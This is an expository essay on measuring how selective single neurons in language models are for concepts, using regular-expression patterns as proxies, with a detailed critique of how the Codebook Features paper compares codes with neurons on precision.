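# Measuring how selective single neurons are for a concept, using text patterns as stand-ins

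## Neurons, concepts and the patterns that stand in for them

A neuron in a language model is selective for a concept if it is active where the concept occurs in a text and inactive elsewhere. Researchers want to measure this selectivity for many neurons at once, but they rarely have human labels for the text. So they often write a simple rule, such as a list of the twelve month names, treat each match as an occurrence of the concept, and count how often the neuron is active on a match. The result depends on the neuron, the rule, and how common the concept is in the text.

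A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the old one. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation on a token is the number at that position for that token. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for a single dimension of any component's output. By this definition, one layer of BERT base, an older language model, has 768 neurons.

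A study's result can depend on which numbers it counts as neurons. Most layers contain a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which expands its input list of numbers into a longer hidden list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each hidden number, and compresses the result. Researchers have used "neuron" for both the hidden numbers and the compressed output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, meaning small sets of components that account for one behaviour of a model, and found that those built from the hidden numbers were about 100 times smaller than those built from the block's output. They hypothesize that the nonlinear function gives individual positions in the hidden list their own roles because it acts on each number separately, whereas the compression mixes them.

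If single neurons detected single concepts, a model would be much easier to understand and control. Some findings are encouraging. Sajjad and colleagues report neurons in translation models that take positive values for present-tense verbs and negative values for past-tense ones, and researchers changed the tense of the translation by changing those values. They also report that relatively few neurons represent months of the year, while many represent open-ended categories such as nouns. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) adds neurons that detect particular tokens and short word sequences to the list of earlier findings.

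Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features of the text than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features occur at once. A neuron that belongs to many combinations will be active on many unrelated things.

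Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, though. Bricken and colleagues also trained models so sparse that superposition was impossible, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors a neuron that responds to two features.

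Polysemanticity is the reason researchers have built other units and compared them with neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of a model that stays as it was. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction (a feature) and fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation. Training includes a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any one token. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features for 512 neurons.

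*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) builds the constraint into the model. At chosen points, the network compares its activation vector with a library of learned vectors, called codes, and passes on the sum of the k most similar codes instead. In the language models the paper analyses, k is 8 and each library holds 10,000 codes. Each code is either on or off. However, the model needs further training with the codes in place, so any finding about what a code detects applies to the altered network.

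Researchers now disagree about how much worse neurons do by comparison. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP block computes. They scored how easy it is to tell the texts that activate one unit from the texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse over the full range of activations. How selective a neuron looks can therefore depend on the threshold a researcher uses to count it as active.

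### Why a pattern takes the place of a reader

One way to find out what a neuron detects is to read the passages on which it is most active. In an early study that Sajjad and colleagues describe in their survey, researchers extracted twenty contexts of five words each for every neuron and named the concepts by hand. Sajjad and colleagues call this method subjective and note that it cannot cover a whole network.

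A pattern proxy is a rule that a computer can apply to the text in place of the reader. Often it is a regular expression, a formula that matches strings of characters. For instance, 2\d\d\d matches a 2 followed by three more digits, and Tamkin and colleagues use it for years that begin with 2. Such a rule takes very little compute to run over millions of tokens, and it gives the same result every time, including when another group reruns it.

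The convenience of text patterns also influences which concepts researchers measure. Bricken and colleagues wrote rules for a handful of features, which they chose partly because the rules were easy to write. They say it would be difficult to write a simple rule for most of their features, such as one for text about fantasy games. Patterns are better suited to concepts with a recognisable written form, such as years, scripts and country names, than to concepts without one, such as sarcasm.

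A pattern's matches can differ from the concept it stands in for, and the activity of a neuron or other unit can differ from both. For the concept "a month of the year", a list of the twelve full names misses "Sept." and wrongly matches the first word of "May I come in?". Tamkin and colleagues label one code "Months (after preposition)"; it is active on "August" in "at Toulon in August". If the label is right, the code should be inactive in "August was dry", although the concept is present and the pattern matches.

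Activity can also fall on a word near the one that expresses the concept. In a model trained on children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues found a code for fighting that may be active on "the" and not on the adjacent word "quarrel". They suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it when needed. Scored against a word-by-word pattern, this would count as one false alarm and one miss. The scores that follow compare activity with pattern matches, not with the concept itself.

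### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens and a pattern marks 200 of them as months. A neuron is active on 150 tokens, and 120 of those are among the 200 marked as months.

| | Marked as a month | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Neuron inactive | 80 | 99,770 | 99,850 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of the active tokens that the pattern marks, which is 120/150, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the marked tokens on which the neuron is active, which is 120/200, or 0.60. The base rate is the share of all tokens that the pattern marks, here 0.2 percent. A neuron that was active at random would have a precision of about 0.002, so months are 400 times as common among this neuron's active tokens as in the text as a whole.

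Papers differ on which measure they call precision and which they call recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the label as the prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth, so its "recall" is precision as defined here, and vice versa. Its worked example shows that precision, in the sense used here, cannot penalise a label for being too broad. A neuron is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Its precision is 1 for the label "pet" and also for "animal", because all six pictures show animals. Recall penalises the broader label, dropping to 0.5 for "animal". Comparing precision with the base rate also reveals the problem, since animals are no more common among the pictures that activate the neuron than in the whole set.

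All of these counts depend on a threshold, the activation above which the neuron counts as active. Suppose a higher threshold leaves the months neuron active on only 60 tokens, 57 of them marked. Precision rises to 0.95 and recall falls to 0.285. With a lower threshold, the same neuron might be active on 1,000 tokens, 180 of them marked, for a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.90. A code has no threshold, so when Tamkin and colleagues compare codes with neurons, they give each neuron the threshold at which its recall equals the code's. The sign of an activation also matters. In many recent models a neuron can take large negative values, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one per sign.

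Research on image classifiers shows that an extreme activation threshold can make a unit look like a better detector than it is when recall isn't reported. One earlier definition took the 60 pictures that activated a unit most strongly and called the unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of them showed the same thing. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied a close version of this test to the image classifier AlexNet, using 721,536 pictures in 1,000 classes. An average class has about 720 pictures, so a unit could score 60 out of 60 while missing about 660 pictures of the same class. The most selective units had poor recall, many false alarms or both.

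### Why rare concepts demand very few false alarms

Precision follows from three quantities: the recall r, the base rate b, and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of unmarked tokens on which the neuron is active. Out of all tokens, a share b carries the mark, and the neuron is active on r of those. A share 1 − b does not, and the neuron is active on f of those. Hence

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

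For the months neuron f is 30/99,800, or about 0.0003, and the formula returns 0.80 as it should.

If a concept occurs once in a thousand tokens and a neuron is active on half of its occurrences, a precision of 0.9 requires a false-positive rate of about 0.000056, or one false alarm in roughly 18,000 unmarked tokens. With one false alarm in a thousand, precision would be only 0.33.

Precision therefore depends on the text as well as the neuron. If the months neuron's recall and false-positive rate stay fixed, its precision rises to 0.98 in a text where months are ten times as common, such as a collection of timetables, and falls to 0.29 in one where they are ten times rarer. Two precisions are comparable only if their base rates are similar.

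Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem with 1,500 two-word phrases. They scored units by AUC, the probability that a unit's activation is higher on a random example with the phrase than on a random one without it. Neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988 out of a possible 1. They then looked at the passage in a large web corpus that most activated each selected unit. In those passages, the learned features were active on the target phrase for 75.6 percent of the phrases, while the neurons were for close to 0 percent. An AUC of 0.988 means that 1.2 percent of the comparisons are in the wrong order. At that rate, if a phrase occurs ten times in a million tokens, about 12,000 tokens without the phrase would activate the neuron more than a random occurrence of it.

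### The difference between two means

An older score does without a threshold. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, studied convolutional networks that process text character by character. Their units were the networks' channels, whose activations they averaged over a sentence. They defined concept selectivity as

selectivity = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (a_max − a_min)

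Here μ₊ is the unit's mean activation on sentences with the concept, μ₋ is its mean on training sentences without it, and the divisor is the unit's range over all training sentences. Sajjad and colleagues describe the score as just the difference between the two means. Dividing by the range makes units with different scales comparable. Selectivity was highest on artificial sentences that repeated the concept and lowest on random ones. The survey warns that such repetitive text may single out units that respond to repetition.

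Unlike precision, the mean difference reflects how strongly a unit responds. If the months neuron were barely active on its 30 false alarms and very active on real months, its precision would not show this difference.

But false alarms barely lower the score when a concept is rare. If the score is applied to tokens and a neuron's activation is either 0 or 1, then μ₊ is the recall r, μ₋ is the false-positive rate f, and the selectivity is r − f, which doesn't depend on the base rate. The months neuron scores 0.5997. A second neuron with the same recall, but active on 1 percent of the unmarked tokens, scores 0.59. In the text of 100,000 tokens, the second neuron is active on 120 months and 998 other tokens, so its precision is 0.11, compared with 0.80 for the months neuron.

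Oikarinen and colleagues list the mean difference (without the divisor) among the scores that fail at least one of their two sanity checks. One check randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, which should lower a reliable score. Deleting 100 of the 200 month labels moves the months neuron's mean difference on average from 0.5997 to 0.5991, while its precision halves to 0.40. Precision fails the other check, which adds incorrect labels, because extra labels can never lower it.

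## Regular expressions against every neuron in a 410M-parameter model

Tamkin and colleagues used precision to compare the codes in a language model with the model's neurons. They picked codes that seemed to detect something simple, wrote a regular expression for each, and searched the network for the neuron that did best on the same expression. On average, the codes' precision was over 30 percent higher than the neurons'. The researchers also released a program that runs this kind of search. Its code includes details missing from their description, such as which token counts when a pattern matches.

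### How a codebook layer works

A codebook layer replaces an activation vector a with the sum of the k most similar codes. It measures how similar a is to each code vector cᵢ by cosine similarity:

sim(a, cᵢ) = a · cᵢ / (|a| |cᵢ|)

If a = (3, 1) and the library has three codes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their similarities to a are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. With k = 1 the layer outputs (1, 0), and with k = 2 it outputs (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).

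Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so doubling a would change nothing. An active code always adds the same vector, and an inactive one adds nothing. Tamkin and colleagues regard this as an advantage for interpretation. If a continuous unit has the value 0.52, a researcher has to decide whether the concept is present, whereas a code is either active or inactive. An ordinary network can also carry information in small activations that a researcher would dismiss as zero, and a codebook layer prevents this.

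The model in the comparison started as Pythia 410M, a publicly available language model with 24 layers. Each layer has an MLP block and an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens through 16 heads working in parallel. The researchers gave every attention head its own codebook of 10,000 codes and trained the whole network further on Wikipedia articles. The MLP blocks have no codebooks in this version, so the network has 24 × 16 × 10,000 = 3.84 million codes.

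Since k is 8, each codebook turns on 8 of its 10,000 codes at every token, so the average code is active on 0.08 percent of tokens. This limits recall. If months make up 0.2 percent of a text, a code with average activity can cover at most 40 percent of them, even if it is never active on anything else. But individual codes can be far from the average. In a one-layer model, a few codes were active extremely often and many were hardly ever active.

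The codebooks make the network somewhat worse at predicting the next token. It is correct 46.7 percent of the time, about as often as a model with 160 million parameters, while the same model trained on the same articles without codebooks is correct 50.5 percent of the time. Training only the codebooks, with the original network frozen, reduced accuracy to about 31 percent.

### From codes to patterns to neurons

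The comparison had five steps:

1. Tamkin and colleagues collected codes whose activity seemed to follow a simple rule, such as being active on years that begin with 2.
2. They wrote a regular expression for each code, in this case 2\d\d\d.
3. They computed the code's precision and recall, treating the expression's matches as the truth.
4. For every neuron, they set the threshold at which its recall equalled the code's.
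5. They reported the highest precision that any neuron reached.

The fourth step prevents a neuron from reaching higher precision just by having lower recall. If the code's recall is low, this step probably helps the neurons, because it keeps only their strongest activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as good as learned features in that range. However, the published plot shows only precision, so a reader can't tell from it whether a code covers most of an expression's matches or a small fraction.

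The headline figure, "over 30% higher average precision", is also ambiguous. If the 30% is in percentage points, the best neurons averaged below 70 percent, since no code can exceed 100. If it is a relative increase, they averaged below 77 percent. Either way, some neurons must have come fairly close to their codes' precision or the codes must have been well short of perfect, and the interpretation of the gap depends on which is true.

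Tamkin and colleagues print the regular expression for years, mention another for countries, and write that their codebase contains the complete list. They plot one point per code but give no table of scores by pattern, so the paper alone doesn't show whether a few concepts account for most of the difference between codes and neurons. They published a version of the work in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Its abstract adds a result on steering the gender of pronouns but gives no figure for the comparison with neurons.

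Every pattern in the comparison began with a code. The experiment therefore tests whether, when a code looks like a good detector of something simple, some neuron detects it equally well. On average, no neuron did. One could also start with neurons that look interpretable, write expressions for those, and search the 3.84 million codes for a match. The paper does not report this reverse test, and its result could be quite different.

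A comparison between hand-picked codes and the best neurons is weak evidence about a typical code. The description of the experiment gives neither the number of codes in the set nor the number examined to assemble it, so we can't tell how unusual the chosen codes were. Tamkin and colleagues say that most codes in their one-layer model had a comprehensible interpretation, while many in larger models did not. On their project page, they add that many codes in the 24-layer model "appear uninterpretable at a glance", and they leave open whether more human effort would make sense of them. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) also reports that the codes of an agent trained in Crafter, a game-like environment, were inconsistent and had no guarantee of being unique.

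### What the released program does

The search program that Tamkin and colleagues released with their web demo follows the same protocol. It may differ from the script that produced the published plot, so its details may not apply to the published result.

The program first finds every match of the expression in the text and assigns it to the token where the expression's first capture group starts. A capture group is a part of the expression in parentheses. If there are no parentheses, the program puts them around the whole expression. For example, a match for 2\d\d\d counts only at the token that contains the 2. If the tokenizer splits "2014" into "20" and "14", a unit that is active only on "14" gets a miss on "20" and a false alarm on "14".

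This could matter a good deal for longer words, because a language model processes text from left to right. If a country's name spans three tokens, the model has processed the whole name only at the third. A neuron that detects the country may well be active there, while the program places the match on the first token.

Parentheses can change which token an expression matches. For months after a preposition, "in (August)" places the match on "August", but "(in|on) (August)" places it on the preposition, because the group with the alternatives now comes first. People often use parentheses in regular expressions just to list alternatives, but here doing so changes which token counts.

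The placement of the match favors codes over neurons. Someone who writes an expression for a code has seen the tokens on which the code is active and can place the match there. The same placement is then used for all the neurons. A neuron that detects the same months equally well, but is active one token later, would have close to zero recall at any useful threshold. To reach the code's recall, the program would have to lower that neuron's threshold until it was active on many other tokens, and its precision would fall sharply.

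Having located the matches, the program computes each code's precision and recall, and discards codes with a recall of 1 percent or less.

It can also search for codes that match a given expression. By default, it returns up to five codes from each codebook, all with a precision above 0.5. The web demo, *Code Browser*, lists saved codes and reads each one's description and expression from a file. Codes collected through such a search would look good partly because they were chosen by the same score that the comparison reports. The paper describes the opposite order, codes first and expressions second, and doesn't mention this kind of search.

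The neurons' thresholds come directly from their activations on the matches. Suppose an expression matches ten tokens and the code is active on six of them, for a recall of 0.6. The program sorts a neuron's activations on the ten matches, say

9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.0, 5.2, 4.8, 3.1, 0.9, 0.2, −1.3

and takes the sixth highest, 4.8, as the threshold. It then counts all tokens in the text on which the neuron's activation is at least 4.8. If there are 15 of them, the neuron's precision is 6/15, or 0.40. The program repeats this for every neuron and keeps the highest precision.

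The best neuron is picked and scored on the same text, so some of its precision may be luck, which favours the neurons. Luck could also have raised the codes' precision if the authors picked them after looking at the text used to score them.

### Neurons that mark a concept with low values

The program counts a neuron as active only when its activation is high. Suppose that in a text of 100,000 tokens, 200 of them months, a neuron takes values between −6 and −5 on months and between −1 and 1 on everything else. These values separate months from other tokens perfectly. For a recall of 0.6, the program sets the threshold at the 120th highest activation among the months. That threshold is below −5, so all 99,800 other tokens are above it too. The neuron's precision is therefore 120/99,920, or 0.0012, which is less than the base rate of 0.002. Its precision would be 1 if the sign of every activation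 were reversed.

Neurons that signal a concept with negative values are possible here because the program uses the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. In many networks, the nonlinear function inside an MLP block cuts off most negative values, so the hidden neurons are naturally "on" when their values are high. The outputs have been mixed again, and a network can use either sign. A simple remedy is to count each neuron twice, once per sign, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did.

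Tamkin and colleagues discuss this problem when comparing codes with sparse autoencoder features. They point out that positive and negative values of one direction in activation space could represent two different things. A network could even use low, medium and high values of the same direction for different things. A neuron is a direction along one of the axes of that space, so the argument applies to neurons too. A search with one threshold per neuron can find a concept represented by the neuron's high values, but not one represented by its middle or low values.

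The effect of this on the published gap is hard to estimate. Adding the second sign can only raise the best neuron's precision or leave it unchanged, so the gap could shrink but not grow. If the best neurons already mark their concepts with high values, little would change. Rerunning the search with both signs would measure the effect and take almost no effort.

### How many neurons the search covered

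The network has 410 million parameters, the weights that training adjusts, and far fewer neurons. Tamkin and colleagues mistakenly write that they searched "all 410 million neurons in the network". In a network like this one, the last step of an MLP block typically turns 4,096 hidden values into 1,024 outputs. That step uses about 4.2 million weights (4,096 × 1,024) to produce 1,024 neurons.

The released program covers the outputs of the attention block and the MLP block in each layer. For this model, that is

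24 layers × 2 blocks × 1,024 outputs = 49,152 neurons

or roughly one neuron for every 8,300 parameters. The authors seem to have used the same definition elsewhere in the paper, since they count 128 neurons in the MLP layer of a smaller model whose blocks each output 128 numbers.

The program leaves out the hidden activations inside the MLP blocks. There are 4,096 per layer, or 98,304 in total, twice the number of neurons it includes. They may also be better candidates, since Arora and colleagues built much smaller circuits from them. If so, the search skipped the neurons most likely to match a simple pattern, and the comparison would show only that codes beat block outputs, not that they beat neurons in general.

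There are 78 times as many codes as neurons in the search. With 3.84 million codes to choose from, it is less surprising that some match a simple pattern closely, and the authors were free to write patterns for exactly those.

Tamkin and colleagues also don't specify whether the neurons "in the network" belong to the model with codebooks or the original model without them. If they searched the model with codebooks, training had rearranged its neurons to suit the codes, which might have made them less selective than before. If they searched the original, the neurons come from a model that predicts text better than the one with codebooks. Researchers deciding whether to interpret an existing model through its neurons would care more about the comparison with the original model's neurons.

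### A test in which the concepts are certain

Tamkin and colleagues ran the same comparison on artificial data, where the tokens at which a concept occurs are known. They built a finite state machine that moves at random between 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten possible successors, all equally likely. The network receives the state numbers one digit at a time, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit well, the network has to identify which state the machine is in.

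The authors trained a four-layer network on these sequences, with codebooks on the attention heads and the MLP blocks and k = 1. In the last three MLP layers, they found codes that were each active on the second digit of one particular state, such as the 0 of state 40. They used each code as a detector for its state and again searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1 percent precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5 percent.

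The second digit of a given state makes up about one token in 200, so a neuron active at random would have a precision of about 0.5 percent. The best neurons' precision was roughly 140 times that. Some neurons in this network clearly respond to individual states, but they respond to other things too. Superposition would explain this, because the network has to represent 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it, with 128 neurons in each MLP layer.

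Here the pattern captures the concept exactly, because each state has one spelling, no synonyms and no other meaning. Every activation on a different state is therefore a real false alarm, and badly written expressions can't explain the gap of 26.6 percentage points. This result is the paper's best evidence that codes can be more selective than neurons.

Even in this setting, a pattern can match digits from two neighbouring states. The pattern for state 40, for example, also matches the sequence 14, 05, where neither state is 40. The released program has an option to keep only the matches that start at the first digit of a state. But regular-expression searches normally skip overlapping matches, so they can miss a real state. In the sequence 14, 44, the search finds the "44" that straddles the two states, then resumes after it and misses the real state 44. The option then discards the straddling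 match as well. If the experiment used this program, the error would affect only some occurrences of the ten states with a repeated digit, so it should hardly change the averages.

The states are known with certainty, but the way the codes were selected could still affect the result. The authors scored codes they had already identified as reliable detectors of one state. In the last three MLP layers, 2,217 codes were active at least once on the evaluation data. The authors report that several states often share a code and that some codes follow no discernible pattern. A code shared by two equally common states can have a precision of at most 50 percent for either one. Leaving out such codes would raise the average.

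One could avoid this by starting from the list of 100 states and choosing the best code and the best neuron for each by the same rule. The result would probably be similar in this case. Tamkin and colleagues write on their project page that the network gives almost every state its own code, so few states would be left with a poor detector. We can't expect the same of the language model, because there is no complete list of the concepts in Wikipedia articles to start from and no reason to assume that most of them have a code.

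The codes in this test also belong to a network that does its task poorly. When it generates sequences, 64 percent of its transitions are ones that the machine allows, compared with 97 percent for the network without codebooks. Letting each codebook turn on 128 codes at a time raises the 64 percent to 96, but then each codebook no longer has just one active code. The 97.1 percent figure comes from the strictest setting, and the paper doesn't report how precise single codes are in the networks that perform well.

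### What precision leaves out

A code with high precision may still have no effect on the network's predictions. Tamkin and colleagues tested this in the finite-state network by replacing the active codes in the MLP layers with codes for a different state. Over 500 random transitions, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those that fit the other state. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, so the information seems to be spread over several layers. The experiment shows that the network uses the codes, but they report no such test for the neurons, so it doesn't add to the evidence that codes are better than neurons.

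For the language model, they turned on codes for topics such as football and checked whether the generated text mentioned the topic. They had looked for candidate codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some passage. Such a football code is active on "the" and "in" as well as on "goal", so it would have very low precision when scored against an expression for football words, even though turning it on makes the model write about football. A unit can therefore score low against a word-by-word pattern and still be related to the concept, and this must be true of some neurons too.

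A generated text counted as mentioning a topic if it contained a word from a simple list. For video games the only search term was "game", which also appears in reports of football matches. Replacing all the active codes in the relevant heads with the code for video games raised the share of texts that counted from 2.5 to 75 percent. The same list was used before and after, so ordinary uses of "game" would have raised the first figure too. A crude pattern is much less of a problem when it affects both sides of a comparison equally. It doesn't affect codes and neurons equally, because the authors wrote the patterns while looking at the codes.

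### The authors' own caveats

Tamkin and colleagues call the comparison on natural text preliminary, and in an appendix they make three claims about its reliability. They don't include these claims in their short summary, published through the research organisation FAR AI, where they report simply that codes predicted simple textual features better than neurons did.

The first claim is that the regular expressions are imperfect, so the reported scores probably understate the true precision of both codes and neurons. For example, the expression for countries includes only some countries and some spellings. If a code is active on a country that the expression omits, a correct activation counts as a false alarm. But an expression can also match too much. The expression `2\d\d\d` matches the number in "2500 soldiers", and a unit active there gets credit for detecting a year. The errors therefore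 may not lower every score, and they may not affect codes and neurons equally. More expressive patterns might reduce such errors, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) introduces a structured language for describing the activation patterns of a model's features. However, a better language wouldn't settle who chooses the pattern.

The second claim concerns that choice. The authors wrote expressions for codes that already had a meaningful interpretation, and they accept that this could create "a slight bias" in the codes' favour. They don't explain why it should be slight. Suppose a neuron is active on every year and on nothing else. If a third of the years in the text begin with 2, its precision against 2\d\d\d is 0.33. The neuron detects years perfectly, but it ranks below a particular code because the expression matches only the years that the code happens to pick out. An expression for all years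 would reverse the ranking. How large is this bias when each expression is fitted closely to a code?

The third claim is that the exhaustive search over neurons mitigates the bias. This is partly right, because a search over 49,152 neurons has more chances to find a high score than a code that the authors fixed in advance. But the search can only help if some neuron makes the same distinction as the code. It doesn't improve the score of a neuron that detects all years, or of one that is active a token too late. It is also unclear how much a search of this size raises the best neuron's score on a large body of text, and whether that increase comes close to offsetting the advantage the codes get from patterns written with them in mind.

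## How errors in a pattern change the measured precision

Tamkin and colleagues suspect that their imperfect regular expressions made both codes and neurons look less precise than they are. A short formula shows when that is true, and how much the measured precision of two equally precise units can differ if the errors differ between them.

### The size and direction of the error

Suppose a unit is active on 100 tokens and 90 of them really are countries, so its true precision p is 0.9. A pattern matches 72 of the 90 countries and, by mistake, 1 of the other 10 tokens. That makes 73 matches among the 100 active tokens, for a measured precision of 0.73. Let s be the share of the unit's true hits that the pattern matches (here 0.8), and f the share of its false hits that the pattern matches (here 0.1). Then

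measured precision = p·s + (1 − p)·f

This is an old formula from the study of imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits Rogan and Gladen (1978) with the method of solving it for p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They show that the error changes direction at

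p = f / (f + 1 − s)

Measured precision is too high when the true precision is below the turning point and too low when it is above. In their example, s is 0.9 and f is 0.3, which puts the turning point at 0.75. At these rates, a unit with a true precision of 0.95 would score 0.87, and one with a true precision of 0.50 would score 0.60.

The claim that imperfect expressions understate precision therefore holds only if they miss more true hits than they match false ones. If there are no false hits (f = 0), the measured precision is p·s, which can't exceed p. A partial list of countries comes close to this case, although Georgia is also a US state and Jordan a surname.

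In relation extraction, the task of finding facts in text, such as who works for whom, researchers often label test data automatically by looking up each pair of names in a database. If the database is incomplete, related pairs can be wrongly labeled as unrelated. *Active Testing* (2020) found 35 such errors in a random sample of 400 pairs from one test set. Scores based on the automatic labels differed from human evaluation by more than 10 percent, mainly because of omissions like these.

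### When a loose pattern overstates precision

A case-insensitive pattern for month names also matches the verb "may". If a neuron is active on "may" in any sense, and 10 of its 100 active tokens are the month and 90 are the verb, its true precision as a month detector is 0.10. The pattern matches all 100 tokens, so the neuron's measured precision is 1.

The same pattern can give the correct precision for a different neuron. If a neuron is active on 80 mentions of months and 20 mentions of days of the week, the pattern matches none of the 20 false hits, so the measured precision of 0.80 is correct. The value of f therefore depends on what else activates the neuron as well as on the pattern.

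Checking a pattern on ordinary text can be misleading. If the pattern wrongly matches the verb "may", the error might affect only one token in a thousand, and a researcher could reasonably dismiss it. But a neuron that responds to particular strings of letters will tend to activate on the same tokens that the pattern wrongly matches, so errors that are rare in the text can still make up most of the neuron's active tokens.

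Some of the expressions that Tamkin and colleagues used match too much text. For example, 2\d\d\d has no markers for the start and end of a number, so it also matches the 2195 in 42195. They also searched for "prince", "crown", "king" and "castle" to check whether generated children's stories were about princesses. This search measured the topics of the stories rather than the precision of codes, but as printed, its pattern would also match "looking" and "making" in an ordinary regular-expression search. Even before they turned on any princess codes, 40 percent of the stories counted as being about princesses.

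Whether the expressions understated precision on average depends on the mix of incomplete and loose ones. The claim is probably right for the countries expression, but the general claim also needs evidence about false matches, which the paper doesn't give.

### Equal errors shrink a gap, and unequal errors can create one

If s and f are the same for a code and a neuron, the difference between their measured precisions is

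(s − f) × (difference in true precision)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a code with a true precision of 0.9 has a measured precision of 0.84, and a neuron with a true precision of 0.6 has a measured precision of 0.66. The true gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.18. As long as s is greater than f, the unit with the higher true precision still scores higher. If this were the only kind of error in the codebook comparison, the real advantage of codes would be larger than the published one.

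However, there's a good reason to expect s to be higher for the codes. Tamkin and colleagues wrote each expression for a particular code, so the expression is likely to include the words and spellings that activate the code. A neuron might detect the same concept through other words that the author never thought to include. Suppose the code and the neuron both have a true precision of 0.9 and none of their false hits match. If the expression matches 95 percent of the code's true hits and 70 percent of the neuron's, then

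- the code scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855
- the neuron scores 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63

The gap of 22.5 percentage points comes entirely from the expression. A neuron with perfect true precision would still score only 0.70.

The errors wouldn't have to be extremely unequal to explain the published result. If codes were measured as 30 percent more precise in relative terms, an expression that matched 95 percent of the codes' true hits and 73 percent of the neurons' would produce the whole gap between equally precise units. But the artificial data allowed almost no such errors and still produced a gap of 26.6 points, so I suspect that bad expressions explain only part of the gap on natural text. We can't tell from the artificial data how large that part is, because they came from a much smaller network.

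Descriptions based on a unit's examples can leave out a large part of its activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), descriptions of features had an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64 when judged against the features' activity, so they missed about a third of the active examples. The paper attributes this to descriptions that mainly reflect a feature's strongest examples, often from one or a few languages, and miss weaker ones. A description written without looking at the unit could easily miss more.

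*Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) reports that up to 53 percent of the automatic labels in a popular relation extraction dataset were wrong, counted by pairs of names. Comparing models on hand-labelled test data instead led to very different conclusions. For example, pretrained models performed best overall but were more prone to false positives than earlier methods.

### A closely fitted pattern also lowers the neurons' thresholds

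An expression written for a code can also put neurons at a disadvantage if it leaves out cases where the code is inactive. Leaving them out raises the code's measured recall. Because the codebook comparison sets each neuron's threshold to match the code's recall, every neuron then needs a lower threshold, which usually causes more false alarms.

Suppose a text mentions countries 1,000 times, and half of these mentions are of European countries. A code is active on 380 of the European mentions, 20 of the other mentions and 20 unrelated tokens. A neuron responds to all countries alike. With a high threshold, it is active on 400 mentions and 40 unrelated tokens. With a low threshold, it is active on 760 mentions and 760 unrelated tokens.

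| | Pattern for all countries | Pattern for European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in the text | 1,000 | 500 |
| Code's recall | 400/1,000 = 0.40 | 380/500 = 0.76 |
| Code's precision | 400/420 = 0.95 | 380/420 = 0.90 |
| Neuron's threshold | High | Low |
| Neuron's precision | 400/440 = 0.91 | 380/1,520 = 0.25 |

The narrower pattern widens the gap from 4 percentage points to 65. The neuron's score drops partly because this pattern misses half of the countries the neuron detects. At the high threshold, that alone would reduce the neuron's precision to 200/440, or 0.45. The rest of the drop comes from the lower threshold.

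Both columns are correct. The code detects European countries much better than the neuron does, but the neuron detects countries in general almost as well as the code. Results from the narrow pattern therefore don't show that neurons are bad at detecting countries.

### Why precision rewards broad patterns

At a fixed threshold, broadening a pattern can never lower a unit's precision. Let A be the set of tokens on which the unit is active, and let P be the set of tokens that the pattern matches. Precision is the fraction of tokens in A that are also in P. Adding tokens to P leaves A unchanged and cannot reduce the number of tokens in both sets. A pattern that matches every token gives every unit a precision of 1.

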